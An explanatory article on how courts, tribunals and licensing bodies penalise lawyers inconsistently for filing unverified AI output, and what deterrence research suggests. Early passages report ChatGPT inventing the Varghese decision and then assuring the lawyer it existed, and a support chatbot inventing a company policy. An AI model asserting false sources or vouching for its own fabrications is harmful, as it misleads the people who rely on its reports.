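# Inconsistent penalties for professionals' careless use of AI, and their effect on deterrence

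## Unverified AI output, penalties and deterrence

Unverified AI output is text, citations, figures or findings produced by an AI system that a professional uses without checking them against a source. The best-documented kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, quotation or publication that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. Lawyers have been filing these in court since 2023, and judges' written decisions provide a public record that other professions mostly lack. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had logged 1,455 such decisions worldwide by 17 May 2026. With a few exceptions, it includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The total includes cases involving people who represented themselves, so it is not a count of careless lawyers,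 and it does not measure how many fabrications went unnoticed.

Courts respond very unevenly to professionals' use of unverified AI output. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) records that some judges only issue a warning, while one federal judge in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay more than $85,000. This unevenness may weaken deterrence, which is the reduction in misconduct that the threat of a penalty causes, either in the person punished (specific deterrence) or in others who might do the same (general deterrence).

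### Why AI output needs checking

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes by picking a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Legal citations are easy for it to imitate because they follow a standard pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can fill in each part plausibly even when no such case exists. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that ChatGPT invented in 2023, had a docket number, a panel of three real federal judges, and a volume and page that belong to an unrelated case. Readers can't tell from the form of such a citation that it is fake, so they have to look it up.

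Asking an AI system whether its output is accurate is no substitute for checking it independently. When the lawyer who had cited *Varghese* asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the main commercial legal databases. Chatbots also make things up outside law. Rodriguez recounts how a software company's support chatbot explained a glitch by inventing a company policy.

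Legal research products try to reduce the problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and writes its answer from them. This helps, but errors remain. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight such systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and the Luxembourg civil code. They broke each answer into factual claims and compared these with reference material. The best system, built on GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8.3% of its answers on the civil code and 20.1% of those on the data protection regulation. The worst did so in 48.3% of its answers on the regulation.

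Those rates cover unsupported claims of every sort, so the rate of wholly invented cases could be much lower, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better. But checking only a sample of claims can miss errors. On the data protection questions, the best system averaged about 18 claims per answer and got only 1.5% of its claims wrong. A lawyer who verified three or four claims would nearly always find them sound, yet one answer in five would still contain an error. Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions that rest on a false premise, which is a concern for advocates, who often ask for authority to support a position they have already chosen.

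### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem famous was Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, in which he alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airline liability. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. He never had the full text of any of them. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the resulting brief for style but opened none of the cases, then signed and filed it on 1 March.

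In *Mata v. Avianca*, Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine. Mata's lawyers sent excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written, and did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. They eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented six decisions. Rodriguez puts the number at nine, the same number Castel had ordered them to produce.

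On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He judged the sum "sufficient but not more than necessary" to deter these lawyers and others, but gave no calculation for it. He thought the lawyers unlikely to repeat the conduct, given the publicity, their remorse and their clean records, so the fine served mainly to warn other lawyers.

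The order was an ambiguous warning. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, precedent in his circuit allowed a penalty only for bad faith. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and lying about a holiday, and Schwartz by giving shifting accounts of what he had done. He wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record would have looked quite different had the lawyers come clean in March or April. Lawyers could conclude from the order that they must check every citation, or only that they must not defend a fake after someone has spotted it. The second conclusion gives them much less reason to check beforehand.

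### Who can punish a professional

Castel acted under Rule 11, the US federal civil rule under which a signature certifies that a filing rests on reasonable inquiry. A judge who finds a breach can strike the document, reprimand the lawyer, require training, impose a fine or refer the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities. The firm normally shares responsibility. The rule also lets a judge make the lawyer pay the other side's legal costs, but only if the other side files a motion for sanctions after giving the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Courts act quickly by legal standards because they already have the offending document. In *Mata*, the penalty came less than four months after the filing.

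The body that licenses a professional can impose heavier penalties than a court can: public reprimand, suspension, or loss of the licence. It acts separately from the court and usually later, since it must receive a complaint or referral, investigate, and hear the professional's side. A court penalty need not lead to discipline. The legal news site Above the Law noted that Castel had not, on his own initiative, referred the *Mata* lawyers for discipline.

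An employer can act fastest, within days, by taking someone off a matter, cutting their pay or dismissing them. But employers seldom publish such decisions, so professionals elsewhere usually learn nothing from them. A client can sue for negligence, but this can take years, and the client must generally prove that the carelessness caused a loss, which is hard. In *Mata*, for example, the court dismissed the claim as out of time. Rodriguez thinks the lawyers wasted a credible argument on that point but does not contend that it would have won.

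These four act independently, so a careless professional's total penalty depends on which of them learn of the error and choose to respond. Lawyers are unusual in having a judge who reads their work and an opponent with a motive to find mistakes, while engineers and accountants often have neither.

### The basic deterrence model

The standard theory of deterrence goes back to Cesare Beccaria in 1764 and Jeremy Bentham soon after. It treats misconduct as a choice in which a person compares the gain with the likely cost. For a professional deciding whether to check AI output, the gain from not checking is the time saved, and the simplest version of the model has the person skip the check whenever

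gain from skipping > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, and its two parts correspond to certainty and severity. Swiftness, the third element in the classical theory, is how soon the penalty follows.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a 2017 review, that the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities: that the authorities catch the offender, that they prosecute, that a court convicts, and that it imposes a sanction. For a lawyer, the corresponding probabilities are that the brief contains a fabrication, that someone notices it, that the judge takes it up, and that the judge then imposes a penalty.

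Some invented figures show how small the overall chance of a penalty can be when each step is uncertain. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, so skipping the check saves $900. Suppose also that one brief in five contains a fabrication, opponents and judges notice half of these, judges take up half of those noticed, and they impose a penalty in four out of five of the cases they take up. The overall chance of a penalty is then 4%. A $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $200, so a lawyer who considers only these sums would not check. To match the $900 saving, the fine would have to be $22,500, or $11,250 if every fabrication were noticed.

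The fine is rarely the only consequence, though. Nagin stresses informal sanctions such as censure and lost standing, which may far exceed the formal punishment and which result more from being caught than from the punishment that follows. If exposure alone costs the lawyer $20,000 in lost reputation, and exposure happens in one brief in ten, the expected cost rises by $2,000 and checking is worthwhile even with no fine. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the reputational loss, which courts do not set.

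In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a 2024 review, the social psychologist Tom Tyler reports that people respond mostly to the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the real one. Schwartz testified that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. Castel did not accept that this belief had lasted into May, but anyone who truly holds it sees no risk of citing a fabricated case, so a larger fine would not deter them.

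A 4% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine both carry an expected fine of $200. In their analysis of prison policy, Durlauf and Nagin similarly hold the product of chance and sentence length fixed and ask which mix of the two works better. Theory gives no single answer about the effect of delay because, as Nagin observes, people are always better off delaying a fine but might sensibly want to get some other punishments over with. Daniel Mears and Mark Stafford argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that certainty, severity and swiftness act in combination and that most research misses this.

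### What criminologists have found about certainty and severity

Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the legal consequence. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Nagin found that studies of police presence consistently show less crime where there are more officers. Studies of longer sentences show much weaker effects. Extra prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two careful studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over found no drop in offending. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, did cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but its cost probably far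 exceeded the benefit.

Tyler agrees in a later review, ranking certainty first, swiftness second and severity last. He warns that the effects are often small. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports a suggested threshold of around 30%, below which a chance of punishment has little or no effect on behaviour. The 4% in the example above is far below that.

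The finding about severity may not fully apply to professionals, because it rests largely on adding years to sentences that were already long. Nagin believes that each increase deters less than the one before, but that increases at the low end still matter. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail had a strong effect on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. Raising a lawyer's fine from $1,000 to $10,000 is an increase at the low end, so the research does not show that the size of these penalties is unimportant.

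The evidence that certainty of punishment deters is also limited because, as Nagin notes, it concerns almost exclusively the chance of being caught. He offers little on the later stages, when an authority that has already caught someone decides whether to punish. Much of the inconsistency in AI cases arises at that point, after a judge has found the fake citation.

Mears and Stafford (2025) say in *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* that researchers have not systematically answered when legal punishments deter, and they list white-collar crime among the neglected areas. Tyler, however, reports that deterrence works better for economically motivated offences than for those committed in the heat of the moment. Skipping a check to save time looks more like an economically motivated offence.

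### What "inconsistent" can mean

Complaints about inconsistent enforcement run together three problems: an unpredictable chance of punishment, an unpredictable size of punishment, and an unclear rule.

The chance of a penalty is unpredictable when two lawyers do the same thing and only one is penalized. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, a California case that Rodriguez describes, the court found three nonexistent citations in a lawyer's papers and warned the lawyer. Other courts have fined lawyers for equal or lesser errors.

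A penalty can be likely but unpredictable in size. The individual fines Rodriguez compiled from federal cases range from $250 to $7,500, before any award of the other side's costs.

When a rule is unclear, lawyers cannot tell which conduct counts as a breach, even if they know what past fines were. US appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find before penalising a lawyer on the judge's own initiative. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have acted the same way, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York judge did not fine a lawyer who had cited three fake cases supplied by his client, because the judge saw at most extreme carelessness.

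In all three situations, the lawyer may also face what economists call ambiguity, which differs from ordinary risk in that the odds are unknown as well as the outcome.

In the basic model of deterrence, penalties of unpredictable size deter as well as predictable ones if the average is the same. A person who weighs only averages treats a certain fine of $5,000 the same as a coin toss between no fine and a $10,000 fine, because both have an expected cost of $5,000. Uneven penalties may still be unjust to those who receive the heavy ones.

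Rodriguez takes the opposite view, arguing that an inconsistent approach to Rule 11 has helped produce sanctions that fail to deter. He points to the continuing rise in cases since *Mata*. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because fabrications can increase as more lawyers use AI, even if each user becomes more careful. In a 2025 survey he cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. His remedies include both a clearer standard and heavier payments. If deterrence is failing, his evidence cannot separate the effect of inconsistency from that of penalties that are too low.

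Unpredictable penalties might instead deter more. Someone who dislikes gambling would fear the coin toss more than the certain $5,000, and unknown odds would make someone who dislikes them even more cautious. But the coin toss would deter a person who tends to expect a good outcome less than the certain $5,000 would.

Tyler finds that people obey rules largely because they regard the authority as legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy by whether its procedures are consistent, neutral and explained. His work suggests that lawyers who see similar conduct lead to a warning in one court and a heavy financial penalty in another might lose respect for the rule and check AI output less, whatever they think their own chances of being punished are.

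It is also possible that few people who file fabricated citations consider the penalties at all. They may trust the tool, or be in a hurry and not think that a citation could be fake. In that case, more consistent penalties would be fairer to the lawyers who receive them but would barely change the number of fabricated citations.

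## How far penalties for fabricated citations differ

Nobody has a complete list of the penalties lawyers have received for fabricated citations. Charlotin's database comes closest, and judges rely on it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted his count of cases involving US lawyers in a February 2026 opinion.

### What Charlotin's database includes and misses

Charlotin generally includes a decision only if a judge or tribunal found or implied reliance on invented material, and he leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing. The few exceptions are decisions in which the judge did not confirm an allegation of AI use, and he calls including them a judgment call. Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of fabrication, the outcome and any sum of money.

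The file held 2,184 decisions from dozens of countries when Vaquill AI, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded it on 12 October 2026. US courts had issued 1,492 of them, of which 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyer entries listed a sum of money, and 116 were marked as including a professional sanction. Others recorded just a warning or an order to explain. The median sum was $3,000, but the sums include both fines and fee awards (orders to pay the other side's legal costs), so this is not the size of a typical fine.

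A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society made a similar selection a year earlier, keeping 114 US cases in which the opponent or the court had traced errors in a lawyer's filing to AI, or suspected that AI had caused them. Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may check their filings less, or they may do more of the work in which opponents look for mistakes. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes, so we can't tell from the 90% figure which explanation is right.

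The database misses fabricated citations that nobody notices. It can also miss those that an opponent spots and raises under Rule 11, because the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. Rodriguez points out that a lawyer who does so escapes sanctions, and the opponent then has no legal reason to tell the judge. Dividing penalties by entries therefore gives, at best, the chance of a penalty once a judge has taken up the matter. The chance that a given fabrication leads to a penalty must be lower, but the database cannot show how much lower.

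Even the number of fabricated citations in a case varies by source. For *Mata*, the lawyers' figure and Rodriguez's already differ, and Charlotin's entry gives a third figure, ten. Anyone comparing penalties for similar conduct has to open the orders and count by one rule. They also have to set a cutoff date, since the database grew from 1,455 decisions to 2,184 in under five months. They need to record fines, fee awards and the legal power the judge used separately, and check each case again later, because another judge may change the sum or a licensing body may act.

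### Fifty federal decisions under Rule 11

Rodriguez collected 50 decisions, from *Mata* in June 2023 to 21 November 2025, in which federal judges considered sanctioning a lawyer over invented material. Judges imposed sanctions under Rule 11 in 43, used another power in two, and did nothing in five. In three of those five, the judge saw no intent to mislead. In a fourth, an Oregon judge was satisfied with the steps the lawyers had already taken.

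Rodriguez's sanction rate of 90% is high partly because he left out cases that ended in a warning. In nearly all of his 50 cases, the judge had already ordered the lawyer to explain, so the lawyer was already likely to be sanctioned.

Judges imposed fines in 31 of the 43 cases. The most common total per case was $1,000, in nine cases, and the median was $2,000. Two or three lawyers sometimes shared the total. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, for instance, the judge fined the lawyer who drafted the papers $3,000 and two others whose names were on them $1,000 each. The highest total, $7,500, was 30 times the lowest, but one of the two fines of that size was only a magistrate judge's recommendation, which a district judge could still change.

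Fee awards varied more. Judges made them in ten cases, and Rodriguez gives the amount for eight. Four were for $5,000 or less, and the largest was $85,567.75, in the Florida case, *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. A judge chooses the size of a fine, but a fee award depends mostly on what the other side spent, so two lawyers who cite the same fake case could owe very different sums if one opponent billed more hours. The *ByoPlanet* lawyer had misused AI across four related cases, and the judge made him pay for all the time his opponents spent answering the affected filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, which involved 28 false or misleading citations across eleven filings, the fees came to $23,495.90 on top of $6,000 in fines.

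Judges also made lawyers tell their clients what had happened (16 cases) or take training (11). In four cases they removed a lawyer, and in two they dismissed the case, which hurts the client as well.

Grouping some of Rodriguez's cases by the number of invented decisions shows how loosely the penalty follows the count.

| Invented decisions | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One, plus an invented contract term | *Kasten Berry* | No sanction |
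| One | *Park* | No fine; referral for discipline; notice to client |
| One, plus an invented quotation | *Lee* | $1,000; referral for discipline |
| One | *Versant Funding* | $1,500 for two lawyers; $5,000 in fees; training |
| Two, plus two invented quotations | *Iovino* | No sanction |
| Two, plus invented quotations | *Gauthier* | $2,000; training; notice to client |
| Two | *Bevins* | No fine; removal from the case; notice to client and state bar |
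| Two | *Davis* | $7,500 recommended; referral for discipline; notice to client |
| Three | *Cohen* and *Hall* | No sanction |
| Three | *Cojom* | $500 |
| Three | *Nora* | $1,000; training; referral for discipline |
| Nine | *Jackson* | $1,000; $6,462.40 in fees; training; notice to client |

Among the lawyers who cited two invented decisions, one received no penalty, one paid $2,000, one lost the right to appear in the case and one faced a recommended fine of $7,500. The lawyer who cited nine was fined less than the lawyer who cited two in *Gauthier*, but owed much more in total because of a fee award.

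The number of fabricated citations is a crude measure of how bad the conduct was, and judges also weighed other factors, such as how the lawyer behaved once caught. The table therefore shows how widely penalties vary, but not how much of that variation is disparity, meaning differences that nothing relevant about the cases explains.

The fine can also be a poor measure of the whole penalty. The smallest fine, $250, went to the lawyer in *Buchanan v. Vuori*, who had submitted eight invented quotations and one invented case. But the judge also struck his filing, referred him for discipline and found him inadequate to represent the class of plaintiffs. Losing the work on a class action could easily cost a lawyer more than any fine on Rodriguez's list.

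Rule 11 does not apply in US state courts or to disputes over discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 for a brief with invented quotations and misstated cases. That equals the largest fine Rodriguez found in two and a half years of federal decisions.

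### Canada's courts and tribunals

In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026), a former commercial litigator in Toronto, tracked every publicly available Canadian decision from February 2024 to June 2026 that flagged a fictitious citation or other misuse of AI. He found 177 decisions from 49 courts and tribunals, including those in which the judge or tribunal member did nothing.

Of the 177 decisions, 60 (33.9%) resulted in no sanction, 82 (46.3%) in a warning, and 35 (19.8%) in what Macintosh Zheng calls a serious sanction. This covers orders to pay costs, referrals to a regulator, contempt proceedings and the striking of a filing. Courts imposed a serious sanction in 37.8% of their 74 decisions. Tribunals, which decide matters such as housing or employment disputes outside the ordinary courts, did so in 6.8% of their 103. Tribunals imposed no sanction, not even a warning, in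 46.6% of their decisions, compared with 16.2% for courts.

Macintosh Zheng presents the gap between courts and tribunals as different treatment of the same conduct. Representation can't account for the gap, although tribunals may see more people without lawyers, who tend to be treated more leniently. Self-represented people accounted for 84.7% of all the decisions and received a serious sanction in 15.3% of theirs, against 44.4% for represented parties. Macintosh Zheng does not break down the court and tribunal figures by representation. But even if all 27 represented parties had been in court, which is the assumption most favourable to representation as an explanation, 47 of the court decisions would have involved self-represented people, and 16 of those (34%) would have ended in a serious sanction. That is still five times the tribunal rate. Other things might explain the gap, such as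 tribunals having narrower powers to penalise.

He offers two reasons why a tribunal might sensibly let a fake citation pass. The tribunal has a heavy caseload and can decide the matter on the arguments that are sound. Deciding that an AI tool invented a citation also requires a finding of fact, which takes work that may not affect the result.

The sums lawyers pay are as uneven in Canada as in the United States. Lawyers personally paid five of the 16 costs orders, for a total of C$18,450. One lawyer owed C$17,550 of that, and the other four orders totalled C$900.

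How often lawyers seem to suffer a real penalty depends on which list one uses. Lawyers had to pay money in at least 38 of Rodriguez's 50 cases (76%), while 27% of the entries for US lawyers in Charlotin's file include a sum, by Vaquill AI's count. The lists overlap, and much of the difference probably comes from the warnings that Rodriguez excluded. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how often lawyers have to pay when a judge notices a fake citation.

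### The heavy end in 2026

Most of the heaviest penalties came after Rodriguez's list ended. By October 2026, the largest sum against a US lawyer in Charlotin's file was $110,204.38, from two orders in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. Federal appeals courts also began to explain their decisions at length, which makes their orders easier to compare.

The Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) arose from lawsuits over a fireworks show in a Tennessee town. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, across three appeals. They ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the cited cases and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers supplied none of this, replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it,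 and accused the court of harassment.

In March 2026 the judges ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and both to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. They set the fines that high because the misconduct covered three appeals and because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Their evidence that smaller fines had failed was the steady stream of similar cases, which has the same weakness as Rodriguez's argument from rising numbers. They also listed four aggravating factors: the lawyers were already appealing against sanctions, both had a record of dishonesty towards courts, they defied the order to explain, and they showed no respect or remorse. While Irion was still briefing these appeals, a lower court had suspended him for five years for lying to it.

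The fines of $15,000 per lawyer were twice the highest in Rodriguez's list, but spread over three appeals they come to $5,000 per lawyer per appeal, which is inside his range. The judges also ordered double costs, because the appeals rule on frivolous cases allowed no stiffer penalty. The law firm Dinsmore, in *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, reports that the other side's filing showed no costs to double, and puts that side's legal fees at $26,315.09. With the two fines, the total is about $56,000. Dinsmore reaches six figures by giving each lawyer's fine as $45,000, but the judges' order sets $15,000 each "in all three appeals". Anyone compiling a record from law firms' summaries would have entered about twice the real total.

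A strict list of AI misuse might leave out *Whiting*, because the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations, as LawNext noted in *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). They held that a lawyer must read and verify every citation, whatever its source. Under that approach, a court doesn't need to find that AI was used, a requirement that Macintosh Zheng thinks discourages Canadian tribunals.

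In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit imposed an ordinary monetary penalty but added unusual sanctions. Mike Sethi, who ran an immigration practice in California, signed an asylum-seeking family's brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to real ones. Law graduates without a licence had written the legal arguments, and neither Sethi nor his colleague William Rounds normally checked the citations. The government's lawyers did not mention the fakes in their reply. Both sides then asked the court to decide without a hearing, but it refused, and Rounds found the fakes while preparing.

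Sethi then told the court that the two cases were typographical errors, and asked to replace them with real cases that had similar names but did not support his points. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, and a few minutes later admitted that somebody might have. The judges later found five more citations to nonexistent cases in Sethi's briefs for other clients, including one of the original two. The family won its appeal.

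On 3 June 2026 the judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. They also made the lawyers give a copy of the order to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in their pending cases, and for two years required everyone at the firm to state under oath whether they had used AI in a filing. They attributed the severity to the repeated dishonesty, and wrote that if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted".

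A firm that depends on immigration appeals in California could lose far more from a six-month suspension from that court than from a $2,500 fine. In February, the Fifth Circuit had also fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and said that more candour would probably have meant a lighter penalty. Vaquill AI's summary of that order mentions no suspension. So within four months, three appeals courts imposed penalties of $2,500, $2,500 each with a suspension, and $15,000 each with legal fees.

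Some of that difference comes from differences in the judges' powers. The Ninth Circuit's rules let the three judges hearing a case suspend a lawyer from the court. In the Sixth Circuit only the chief judge can do that, so the *Whiting* judges could refer the lawyers to him but could impose only financial penalties themselves. The rule on frivolous appeals allowed only fees and costs. To impose fines, they had to use the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings, which in that circuit requires bad faith or something close to it.

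Trial judges have also chosen quite different kinds of penalty. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that on 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock took all four lawyers off the case. She also banned the two who had come from other states from practising in the district for two years.

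Judges also differ on who should answer for a shared filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware magistrate judge who found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district whom out-of-state lawyers often have to work with. He accepted responsibility, though he said he had received the brief at the last minute. In *Mattox*, the Oklahoma judge had barred the local counsel from sponsoring any out-of-state lawyer in the district for a year.

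### When the licensing body acts

A suspension by a court applies only in that court, while professional discipline can stop a lawyer from practising anywhere in a state. Sethi and Rounds kept their California licences, and the judges sent their order to the State Bar of California to decide on any further discipline.

The clearest example is *People v. Crabill*, in which Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day on 22 November 2023, five months after the *Mata* order. According to Vaquill AI's summary of the order, he was to serve 90 days, with the rest on hold as long as he completed two years of probation. He had discovered the fake citations before a hearing but did not tell the judge, and then falsely blamed a legal intern.

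The Colorado lawyer's conduct resembled that of the lawyers in *Mata*, who shared a $5,000 fine with their firm. The Colorado lawyer lost three months of practice, which would cost most lawyers several times as much. The main difference was that the Colorado case reached a disciplinary judge, while Judge Castel made no referral of his own in *Mata*.

In 19 of the 43 cases in which Rodriguez records a Rule 11 sanction, the judge either referred the lawyer for discipline (13) or ordered a report to a state bar without a referral (six). His tables don't show how many referrals led to a reprimand or suspension, or how long the licensing bodies took. Charlotin marks cases that led to a professional sanction, but either a court or a licensing body can impose one, so the mark doesn't show what came of a referral.

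If the licensing body waits for a referral, discipline is delayed for at least as long as the court takes to make one. In *LNU* the judges took more than seven months from the hearing to the order that sent the matter to the State Bar. In *Whiting* the court combined the three appeals in August 2025 and issued the sanctions the following March, but it referred the matter to its chief judge, not to the Tennessee authorities that license the two lawyers. In the other 24 of Rodriguez's 43 cases the judge ordered neither a referral nor a report, so discipline would depend on somebody else making a complaint.

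## Which differences in penalty are justified

A lawyer who lies about a fake citation arguably deserves a heavier penalty than one who corrects it the same day, so uneven penalties are not unfair in themselves. It matters how much of the variation is disparity, meaning different penalties for similar cases. Researchers have been trying to measure disparity in prison sentences since the 1970s, either by giving many judges the same case or by comparing judges who receive their cases at random.

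### The same files in front of fifty judges

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported an experiment that federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran on themselves. Over six weeks, 50 judges each received up to 30 presentence reports, which probation officers write about a convicted person's crime and background. Twenty were real reports with names, places and dates altered, and the organisers had chosen them as typical of the judges' work. Each judge wrote down the sentence they would impose. Because the judges all had the same file, differences between cases could not explain differences in their sentences.

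In an extortion and racketeering case, the sentences ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a securities fraud case, they ran from a $2,500 fine to two years in prison. The judges agreed on whether to impose any prison time in only four of the 20 cases. With the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case left out, they still disagreed in 12 cases.

Few of the judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Of the 29 whose average severity was near the middle, 26 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten mildest in another. Judges with more years on the bench disagreed as much as newer ones.

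The organisers used the other ten files to test whether particular features of a case caused the disagreement. They made two versions of each file and randomly assigned judges to read one or the other. In one file, half the judges read that the defendant had pleaded guilty, and half that he had been convicted at trial. Judges did disagree about how some features should affect the sentence. In a heroin-selling case, Partridge and Eldridge asked 43 judges what they would have done if the defendant had been an addict. Fifteen would have kept the same sentence, five would have reduced it, one would have increased it, and 12 would first have committed him for observation. But Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling such disagreements would not noticeably have narrowed the range of sentences. Courts could likewise agree on which features matter in AI cases and still punish the same lawyer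 very differently, because they disagree about what an ordinary case deserves.

The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have decided less carefully than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might have exaggerated the disagreement a little. But giving every judge the same report probably hid some disagreement, since in practice probation officers describe similar people differently.

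### Judges who receive cases at random

Real sentences don't rely on hypothetical cases, but they are hard to compare because no two defendants are alike. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge gets about the same mix of crimes and defendants. A large gap between two judges' average sentences therefore probably comes from the judges.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used this method to study the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines are a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the crime on one axis and the offender's record on the other. Each box gives a sentencing range whose top is 25% above its bottom. At first, judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the average sentences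 of two typical judges in the same office differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence grew, from about 29 months to about 35, judging by these figures.

*United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, and two Supreme Court rulings in 2007 loosened them further. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who sentenced them. Before *Booker*, getting a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than roughly five judges in six) added 2.6 months to a sentence. After the 2007 rulings, it added 5.3 months. In the 2014 published version, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang also found that disparity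 between judges had doubled. Prosecutors were probably another important source of disparity, because they seemed to consider who the judge was when deciding whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

Comparing judges' averages does not show whether a judge is harsh in one kind of case and lenient in another. The 1974 experiment suggests that most judges vary in this way, so the random-assignment figures probably understate how much the choice of judge matters in a single case.

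None of these researchers measured deterrence. Partridge and Eldridge had no real offenders to observe. Yang, like Anderson and colleagues, studied the length of sentences out of a concern for fairness, and did not test whether fewer people broke the law when sentences became more even. Anderson and colleagues quote James Bennett, a former head of the federal prisons, who believed that uneven sentences were a major cause of prison riots, but that is an opinion about people already in prison. This research therefore offers a way to find unfair penalties for AI misuse, but no evidence that removing them would lead lawyers to check their work more.

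### Discipline of doctors in different states

US doctors, like lawyers, answer to a separate licensing body in each state. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found large differences in how often these bodies disciplined doctors from 2010 to 2014. Gavin's summary for their university, *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, gives a national average of 3.75 disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, compared with 7.93 in Delaware and 2.13 in Massachusetts. For major actions, such as suspending a licence, the rate ranged from 0.64 in New York to 2.71 in Delaware. According to The Hospitalist, a large, unexplained gap remained after Harris and Byhoff allowed for each state's supply of doctors and malpractice climate.

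In a later comparison for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors in Ohio and 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana, a nearly 11-fold difference. Delaware had dropped to 51st of the 54 boards they ranked, with a rate of 0.31, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?* This ranking and the earlier one define a serious action differently, and Delaware's board took only seven serious actions in those three years, so a few cases could change its rank considerably.

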